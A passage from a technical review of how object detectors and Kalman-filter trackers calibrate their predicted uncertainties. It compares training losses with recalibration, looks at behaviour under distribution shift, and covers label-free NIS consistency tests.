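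Both versions used the same per-example loss, so its form cannot explain the difference. Bhatt and colleagues discuss the comparison only in their appendix, where they attribute the fully trained network's overconfidence to the "mean seeking nature" of the NLL. This explanation concerns how the mean is learned, not the lack of a constraint across examples.

The comparison does not establish the mechanism. When the whole network is trained, the gradient for the mean contains the factor $1/\sigma^2$, so boxes that already fit well have the most influence on the shared weights. As their errors shrink, σ shrinks too, which increases their influence further. Freezing the boxes prevents this feedback. It also forces σ to depend on features that the network learned for detection, which makes it harder to memorise the residual of each training box. Either effect could explain the result, as could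 a difference in training time. It would help to measure $m$ on the training images, because a value near 1 there, compared with 2.2 on the test images, would suggest that overfitting had made the training residuals too small.

The results also count in f-Cal's favour. Its networks did not become overconfident like the fully trained NLL network, even though the layers that determine the boxes must have been retrained, because mAP changed. With the Wasserstein term added, ECE(q) on KITTI was 0.007 instead of 0.933. A batch term may therefore prevent overconfidence in a network that has to keep training, perhaps because the term's main gradient vanishes once $m = 1$. Bhatt and colleagues do not report the clean control, which would use the same starting weights and number of training steps but set f-Cal's λ to zero.

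*Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) had already used a frozen detector on KITTI, training a variance branch with the NLL and then fitting one scaling factor on separate images. The paper froze the detector so that σ would represent uncertainty on unseen data. Strictly, that requires training the branch on images not used to train the box predictor, as in cross-fitting.

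Full NLL training lowered mAP on KITTI from 54.5 to 51.8, which is not typical of the literature. *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty* (2023) cites several studies in which the same loss made 2D and 3D detectors more accurate. In some of those studies, the predicted uncertainties rose with occlusion and distance but did not correlate with the IoU of the boxes.

### Later comparisons for class confidence

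Most later work on calibrating detectors during training concerns the class score, the predicted probability that a detection is correct. For several years, papers reported that special training losses beat temperature scaling. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* and found that temperature scaling beat the special losses.

The experiments used Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, on COCO images. The uncalibrated detector had a detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) of 12.8%. Cal-DETR, the best of five training methods, reduced it to 8.7%. Isotonic regression fitted after training reduced it to 1.3%, and Platt scaling, which adjusts the score with a scale and a shift, reduced it to 0.9%.

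Kuzucu and colleagues trace the earlier results to flaws in the comparisons:

- Earlier papers fitted the correction on a different dataset from the one used for testing. Isotonic regression fitted on Objects365 gave a D-ECE of 14.2% on COCO, which is worse than no correction.
- They also counted only detections with a confidence above 0.3. In one comparison, Cal-DETR was the best method at exactly that threshold, and temperature scaling beat it at all the others.
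- On Cityscapes, the baseline detector had not trained for long enough. With four times as many epochs and larger images, its D-ECE fell from 13.8% to 2.9% without any calibration method, compared with 4.0% for Cal-DETR.

The last item is also a reason for caution about f-Cal's results, because an undertrained or badly trained baseline can make almost any new loss look good. They also found that Platt scaling fitted to minimise D-ECE raised LaECE, which also takes box quality into account, from 13.2% to 16.3%. A method that targets one calibration measure can therefore do worse on a related one, and this applies to ECE(q) too.

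Recalibration did not always reduce calibration error. On Obj45K, a test set of images from another source, LaECE0 was 17.2% after isotonic regression and 16.4% without it. An older argument for training losses was that they handle such changes in the data better than recalibration does. *Beyond Classification* (2023) cites evidence for this from image classifiers and also notes that training losses need no held-out labels.

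*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) accepts the result of Kuzucu and colleagues and concludes that a training loss is worthwhile only if it targets something that later rescaling cannot recover. Its example is detecting tiny people in infrared drone images, where a shift of a pixel or two can decide whether a box counts as correct. The IoU rule therefore gives the network misleading labels during training. For box uncertainty, a training loss could similarly target a more accurate mean or a σ that identifies the difficult boxes, since no global correction can supply either.

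### Later comparisons for box uncertainty

Results for class scores don't necessarily hold for σ. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) proposes a training loss for both the class score and the box position, but few papers compare training losses with recalibration for box variances.

Beemelmanns and colleagues used nuScenes, with one detector for cameras and one for LiDAR. They trained the variances with either the NLL or the energy score, then fitted corrections on 40% of the validation set and tested on the other 60%. The table gives the miscalibration area × 100, averaged over the ten object classes.

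| Method | Camera: position | Camera: size | Camera: heading | LiDAR: position | LiDAR: size | LiDAR: heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 4.4 | 4.6 | 11.4 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 14.6 |
| Energy score | 6.9 | 7.1 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| NLL, same factors for all classes | 4.0 | 5.1 | 9.7 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| NLL, separate factors for each class | 1.7 | 2.1 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| Variance from distance alone, by class | 2.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 7.7 |

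Neither training loss was consistently better, and temperature scaling with separate factors for each class beat both in every column. Factors shared by all classes helped much less and made the size variances worse. The variances were too small in some cases and too large in others, so a shared factor could not correct them all, and pooling the groups partly cancelled the errors.

The method in the last row replaces the network's σ with a linear function of the object's distance, fitted for each class. It scores better than the uncorrected network in all but one column, where the two are about equal, even though it does not account for whether a particular car is occluded. The miscalibration area measures only average coverage, so the table cannot show which method would help a tracker most.

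Estimating uncertainty from repeated predictions worked badly. A six-member ensemble had a position error of 28.9 with cameras, and Monte Carlo dropout had 35.9. Beemelmanns and colleagues blame the step that groups boxes from different runs, which merged neighbouring objects such as traffic cones.

For class scores, they found the same pattern as Kuzucu and colleagues. With cameras, D-ECE was 8.6% without calibration, 9.3% with Cal-DETR and 3.0% with isotonic regression fitted to each class. They note that Cal-DETR was designed for 2D images and does not account for the large differences in class frequency in nuScenes, so this is not its best setting.

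### The missing replication of f-Cal

None of these later experiments includes f-Cal or any other loss that matches a batch statistic. *Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty Calibration for Regression and Object Detection* (2022) lists f-Cal, the MMD loss and the calibration loss as ways to calibrate regression during training, but focuses on recalibration. No independent group appears to have published a replication of f-Cal's detection results.

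The evidence for f-Cal on detection therefore comes from one research group, one detector architecture and apparently one run per setting. A replication would need several seeds, isotonic regression as a baseline, and temperature scaling applied to the fully trained NLL network as well as to the one with a frozen detector. It should also include separate factors for each class, which made the largest difference on nuScenes but were not tested by Bhatt and colleagues.

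## When the data differ from the training data

Bhatt and colleagues designed f-Cal on the assumption that the data resemble the training data and epistemic uncertainty is low. This assumption fails when a car drives into snow or gets a new camera.

### Why a calibrated σ can fail

Suppose a detector is calibrated in clear weather, where its distance errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 m and it predicts σ = 0.5 m. In snow, the standard deviation of the errors doubles to 1.0 m, but the predicted σ stays the same. The standardised residuals double on average, so $m$ rises from 1 to 4. The detector is now overconfident, like the camera in the fusion example. Its nominal 95% interval still extends 1.96 predicted standard deviations to either side, but that is only 0.98 actual standard deviations, so the interval covers about 67% of the labels.

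A batch-level loss cannot prevent this, because it needs labels to compute residuals and is applied only to training images. If no training image shows snow, networks that raise σ in snow and networks that lower it can satisfy the loss equally well. The σ a network predicts in snow then depends on how it happens to extrapolate. The NLL has the same limitation.

A fixed recalibration factor cannot correct the variances for both clear weather and snow, even if the held-out data include snow. If 20% of the held-out cases are from snow, the pooled $m$ is $0.8\times1+0.2\times4 = 1.6$. After scaling the variances by 1.6, nominal 95% intervals cover 99% of the labels in clear weather and 78% in snow. The overall coverage is still 95%, so checking all cases together does not reveal either error.

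Calibration on average can also break when only the proportions of familiar kinds of image change. In the earlier example of occluded and visible cars, the variance factors of 1.2 and 0.8 averaged to 1 because the groups were equally large. In heavy traffic, where 90% of the cars might be occluded, $m$ would rise to 1.16.

### A few labels from the new setting

Feng and colleagues measured how much of a correction's benefit remains when they switch their LiDAR detector from KITTI to nuScenes data. The table gives the ECE averaged over the class score and the box variables.

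| Correction | On KITTI | On nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.159 | 0.218 |
| Temperature scaling fitted on KITTI | 0.059 | 0.126 |
| Isotonic regression fitted on KITTI | 0.011 | 0.120 |
| Temperature scaling fitted on 1% of nuScenes | – | 0.078 |
| Isotonic regression fitted on 1% of nuScenes | – | 0.030 |

Both KITTI corrections still nearly halved the error on nuScenes, so some of the detector's miscalibration must be common to the two datasets. But isotonic regression lost almost all of its advantage over temperature scaling. Evidently the rough correction of scale still applied to nuScenes, but the detailed shape that isotonic regression had learned on KITTI did not. With labels from 1% of nuScenes, isotonic regression was again clearly better than temperature scaling, and recalibrating on this small sample worked better than recalibrating on the whole KITTI set.

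### Unlabelled data from the new setting

A car can record unlabelled images of its new surroundings at no extra cost, but labelling them takes time and money. Losses designed for covariate shift are meant to use these unlabelled images. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of the labels for any given input does not. For example, snowy images become more common, but each snowy image has the same distribution of true distances.

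Most of these methods use importance weighting, which weights each labelled case by how much more common its input is in the new setting than in the old one. Dong and colleagues note a known weakness, which is that these weights can become huge. Suppose 1 in 1,000 held-out images shows snow, compared with half of the images in the new setting. A snowy image then gets a weight of 500 and a clear one a weight of about 0.5, so in a held-out set of 1,000 images, the one snowy image has half of the total weight. If the held-out set has no snowy images, no finite weight can make up for their absence.

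Dong and colleagues show that matching the whole input distribution is unnecessary. Their condition concerns classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to variances. Let $e(x)$ be the network's expected squared error on image $x$, which is the same function in both settings under covariate shift. Among all images with the same stated σ, the mean squared error is the average of $e(x)$. A σ calibrated in the old setting therefore stays calibrated in the new one if this average is unchanged for each stated value. This can hold even when snow increases the error, provided σ increases to match.

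Nobody knows $e(x)$ for unlabelled images, so Dong and colleagues estimate the corresponding quantity for classes with an extra output layer trained on labels from the old setting. Their loss therefore works only to the extent that this layer is right about the new images. In one test, they trained a small network on two sets of digits and tested it on a third, of photographed house numbers. Its ECE was 61.9% without calibration, 21.5% with their loss, and 1.0% after training with labels from the new setting.

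A new sensor can also violate the covariate shift assumption that the relation between image and label stays fixed. If a replacement lens magnifies twice as much as the old one, a car at 40 m fills as many pixels as a car at 20 m used to, so the same pixels now correspond to a different true distance. Any method that relies on this assumption will miss the error, however many unlabelled images it has.

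### Query2Uncertainty: a correction that depends on familiarity

Query2Uncertainty, a method by Beemelmanns and colleagues for transformer-based 3D detectors, uses no data from the new setting. It estimates how familiar each detected object is and adjusts the object's predicted variance accordingly. The method has five steps.

1. The detector starts with 900 learned vectors called object queries. Over several layers, each query gathers information from the camera images or laser points until it describes one candidate object with 256 numbers. The output layers turn these numbers into a class, a box and the variances of the box.
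2. After training, the method runs the detector on the training set again and keeps the final queries that matched real objects. For each class, it fits a normalising flow to them, which gives a probability density for any query.
3. For a new candidate, it computes the density of the query, weighting the classes by their frequency. A low density means that the query resembles few training objects.
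4. It expresses the logarithm of the density as a score $d$, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for held-out objects.
5. It corrects the variance with

$$\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 = (s\,\sigma^2+b)\,\big(1+\gamma\tanh(a\,d)\big).$$

The constants $s$, $b$ and $a$ minimise the miscalibration area on ordinary held-out data. If $a$ is negative, unfamiliar objects get a larger variance. With $s = 1$, $b = 0$, $a = -1$ and $\gamma = 0.3$, an object one standard deviation less familiar than average gets a 23% larger variance and an 11% larger σ.

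The constant $\gamma$ caps the correction so that extreme densities can't produce extreme variances. Beemelmanns and colleagues set it to 0.3 for the camera detector and 0.15 for the LiDAR detector. The familiarity term can therefore raise σ by at most 14% with cameras and 7% with LiDAR, however strange an object looks. For the detector whose errors double in snow, the variance should grow by a factor of 4, but the camera version allows a factor of only 1.3. That would lower $m$ from 4 to about 3.1 and raise the coverage of a nominal 95% interval from 67% to 74%.

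The method is also limited because it learns how error changes with familiarity from ordinary data. It assumes that errors grow in fog as they do for slightly unusual objects in normal traffic.

### Results in normal and corrupted conditions

Beemelmanns and colleagues simulated shifts by corrupting nuScenes data at three levels of severity. The corruptions included snow, fog and darkness for cameras and missing laser beams for LiDAR. They fitted all corrections on uncorrupted data, with separate constants for each class. The table gives the miscalibration area × 100 for box positions.

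| Method | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | LiDAR, normal | LiDAR, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL, uncorrected | 4.4 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Variance from distance alone | 2.4 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Query2Uncertainty | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Six-member ensemble | 28.9 | not tested | 23.1 | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 35.9 | not tested | 31.6 | not tested |

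Corruption more than doubled the calibration error that remained after temperature scaling, and tripled it for LiDAR. On corrupted data, Query2Uncertainty improved on temperature scaling by 6% with cameras and 23% with LiDAR, but it did not restore normal calibration. The variance based on distance alone fell furthest behind. This is expected, since the formula gives a car at a given distance the same σ in fog as in sunshine.

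These shifts were milder than the doubled error in the example. If every σ were wrong by the same factor, an area of 5.3 would mean σ was about 15% too small, while doubled errors would give an area of 20.5. Either the network's σ grew with the corruption, or the evaluation excluded the worst errors, because it counts only boxes within 2 m of a real object.

The averages also hide a failure. The next table separates the LiDAR corruptions.

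| Corruption | NLL, uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Query2Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 5.9 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Fog | 6.4 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Motion blur | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Missing points | 6.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Missing beams | 6.8 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Spatial misalignment | 8.2 | 7.6 | 8.9 |

With a misaligned sensor, Query2Uncertainty was worse than no correction, probably because shifting the whole point cloud moves every box but leaves the cars looking ordinary, so their queries still resemble those from training. With cameras, the method was weakest at night, when it did not improve on temperature scaling for box positions (an area of 3.0 versus 2.9), although it did make the class scores better calibrated.

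It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from familiarity. Temperature scaling has one constant for each output, whereas Query2Uncertainty has three, including the offset $b$, and Beemelmanns and colleagues do not report results for the offset without the density term. The density term seems to contribute, because the error on corrupted LiDAR data fell from 4.6 to 4.0 as $\gamma$ rose from 0.05 to 0.15. Using a simple mixture of Gaussians as the density model gave nearly the same calibration as the flow and took 0.6 ms instead of 9 ms.

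Beemelmanns and colleagues tested ensembles and dropout only in normal conditions, where both performed badly. Both methods estimate epistemic uncertainty, so they might help under shift, but it is still unknown whether they help these detectors on corrupted data.

A change of city hurt the camera detector more than any of the corruptions did. When the detector was trained and calibrated on scenes from Boston and tested in Singapore, the area for positions was 10.1 without correction, 8.6 with temperature scaling and 8.4 with Query2Uncertainty. Query2Uncertainty removed only a sixth of the error, though Beemelmanns and colleagues describe this as robust performance. Part of the gap may come from having fewer training scenes. The method did better on class scores, with a D-ECE of 3.6% compared with 5.1% for isotonic regression.

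### Does a state estimator benefit?

Lower calibration error matters only if another component makes better use of the predicted uncertainties. *Aleatoric Uncertainty from AI-based 6D Object Pose Predictors for Object-relative State Estimation* (Jantos, Weiss and Steinbrener, 2025) tested this on a drone that inspects power poles. A network estimates the position and orientation of the pole's insulators from each camera image. An extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear systems, combines these estimates with motion sensor readings to estimate the drone's position.

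Jantos and colleagues froze a trained network and added two small output networks to predict the variances of the three position and three rotation components. They trained only these two networks, using the NLL, for 10 epochs on synthetic images. The added networks increased the processing time per image from 106.7 to 107.4 ms on the type of computer used on the drone. The filter then used the predicted variances instead of a fixed measurement noise based on the average validation error.

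They also tested a version of the filter that switches its reference, the object whose pose it holds fixed to anchor its map. With predicted variances, the filter can use whichever insulator has the smallest total variance at that moment. The table gives the average root mean square errors over five synthetic and seven real flights.

| Measurement noise in the filter | Synthetic: position | Synthetic: orientation | Real: position | Real: orientation |
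|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.140 m | 2.41° | 0.172 m | 2.21° |
| Predicted for each image | 0.141 m | 2.44° | 0.179 m | 2.21° |
| Predicted, with anchor switching | 0.126 m | 2.18° | 0.146 m | 2.01° |

Using the predicted variances alone did not make the filter more accurate. On real flights, the position error was slightly worse in six of seven cases. The practical benefit was not having to choose the noise level by hand. Accuracy improved only with switching, which depends on identifying the insulator whose prediction is most certain. The gain is therefore evidence that the variances rank the predictions well, but little evidence that they are calibrated.

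In a separate test with household objects, the filter used predicted variances to weight measurements and to reject doubtful ones. The average position error fell from 0.425 to 0.311 m and the orientation error from 25.5° to 11.7°. Jantos and colleagues do not report results for weighting alone, so the two effects cannot be separated.

Jantos and colleagues report evidence on consistency only for the network's intervals. On a synthetic flight, nominal 95% intervals contained 95% to 100% of the true values for nearly every component, but only 84% for the distance to one insulator. The printed formula extends these intervals by half of 1.645 stated standard deviations (σ) to either side, which should cover only 59% of Gaussian errors. If they computed coverage this way, σ was far too large. If the formula is a misprint, most of the intervals were slightly too wide. For nearly symmetrical objects,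 the intervals for one rotation component were clearly too narrow, containing 23% of the true values for a mug and 31% for scissors.

None of this shows whether the filter's uncertainty estimate was right. The filter treats errors in successive images as independent, but two images taken a fifteenth of a second apart show almost the same view. If 15 images all have the same 3 cm error, the filter's formula gives an uncertainty of $3/\sqrt{15} \approx 0.8$ cm for their average, but the average is still off by 3 cm. Jantos and colleagues also report no coverage for the real flights, where the change from synthetic to real images could have affected σ.

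### A running test without labels

A filter can check some of this during operation. Before each measurement arrives, it predicts what the sensor should report. The difference between measurement and prediction is the innovation $\nu$, and the filter states a covariance $S$ for it, which adds the uncertainty of the prediction to the stated variance of the sensor. The normalised innovation squared is

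$$\mathrm{NIS} = \nu^\top S^{-1}\nu.$$

The normalised innovation squared (NIS) is a Kalman filter's equivalent of a squared standardised residual. If the filter's assumptions hold, the NIS follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean is the number of measured quantities. Computing it requires no ground truth, as *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out. A related statistic, the normalised estimation error squared (NEES), compares the filter's estimate with the true state, so it can be computed only when the true state is known.

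One NIS value is weak evidence about calibration, for the same reason that one label is. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) averages NIS over a window of recent measurements. For $n$ measurements of one quantity, the sum of the NIS values follows a chi-squared distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom if the innovations are independent. An average above an upper limit indicates overconfidence, and one below a lower limit indicates underconfidence. In operation, the average is taken over successive moments of one drive instead of many repeated drives. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) notes that this substitution relies on ergodicity, the assumption that averages over time equal averages over repetitions.

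Suppose the filter predicts a car's distance with an error of 0.5 m and the camera reports σ = 0.5 m, so that $S = 0.5$ m². In snow, the camera's actual error rises to 1.0 m, but its reported σ stays the same. If the prediction error also stays the same, the innovations have a variance of $0.25+1.0 = 1.25$ m², and the average NIS becomes 2.5. This is lower than the camera's own $m$ of 4 because $S$ also includes the prediction's variance, which is still accurate. The table shows how quickly a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would detect the change.

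| Measurements in the window | Upper limit for the average NIS | Chance of an alarm in snow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.63 | 10% |
| 20 | 1.88 | 77% |
| 50 | 1.52 | 99% |

At 15 images per second, 50 measurements take a little over three seconds. Shorter windows react faster but are noisier. *PlugTrack* (2025), a method for tracking objects in video, uses only three frames per coordinate to decide how far to trust a Kalman filter's prediction over a learned one. Even with a correct filter, a three-frame average falls between about 0.07 and 3.1 in 95% of cases.

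### What the test cannot detect

A high average can have several causes. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) notes that the covariance may be too small or there may be a significant bias. A car that brakes harder than the filter's motion model allows would also raise the average, even if the camera's σ were perfect.

The test can completely miss a constant bias. If a camera places every car 2 m too close, the filter soon settles on the wrong distance, and its predictions match the biased measurements. The innovations are then small and centred on zero. A misaligned sensor or a new lens produces this kind of error, and detecting it requires a second sensor, such as a radar. The test also misses objects that the network fails to detect, because they produce no innovation, and measurements that a tracker has already discarded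 for being too far from its prediction.

Errors can also cancel within the statistic. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) simulated drone tracking with mobile-phone signals and found an average NIS of 0.55, where a correct filter would average 3. This made the stated measurement noise look too large, yet the filter was overconfident. The paper attributes this to correlations between axes and rare large errors in the measured direction. It also found that no single setting of the measurement noise could make the filter consistent.

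The test also needs a filter that is already consistent. *CANMOT* (2026) evaluated Kalman-filter trackers for driving, and none had consistent uncertainties or passed a chi-squared test. One version, with noise settings tuned for each object class, had an average NEES of 20.4 instead of the expected 9, so its errors were about 1.5 times as large as stated. With such a tracker, the theoretical limit would trigger constant alarms. An engineer could instead set the limit from NIS values recorded in normal driving, but the test would then detect only whether the tracker had become worse, not its original overconfidence.

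Comparing several measurements from the same image can reveal errors without relying on the filter's history. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates several points on a runway and estimates the uncertainty of each. The system tests whether the points fit together geometrically, given those uncertainties. On ordinary validation images, the test statistic closely followed its chi-squared distribution. A simulated error that put the far end of the runway 184 m in front of its true position produced values clearly separate from the normal ones. If all the points were misplaced but matched some other view of a runway, they would still pass the test.
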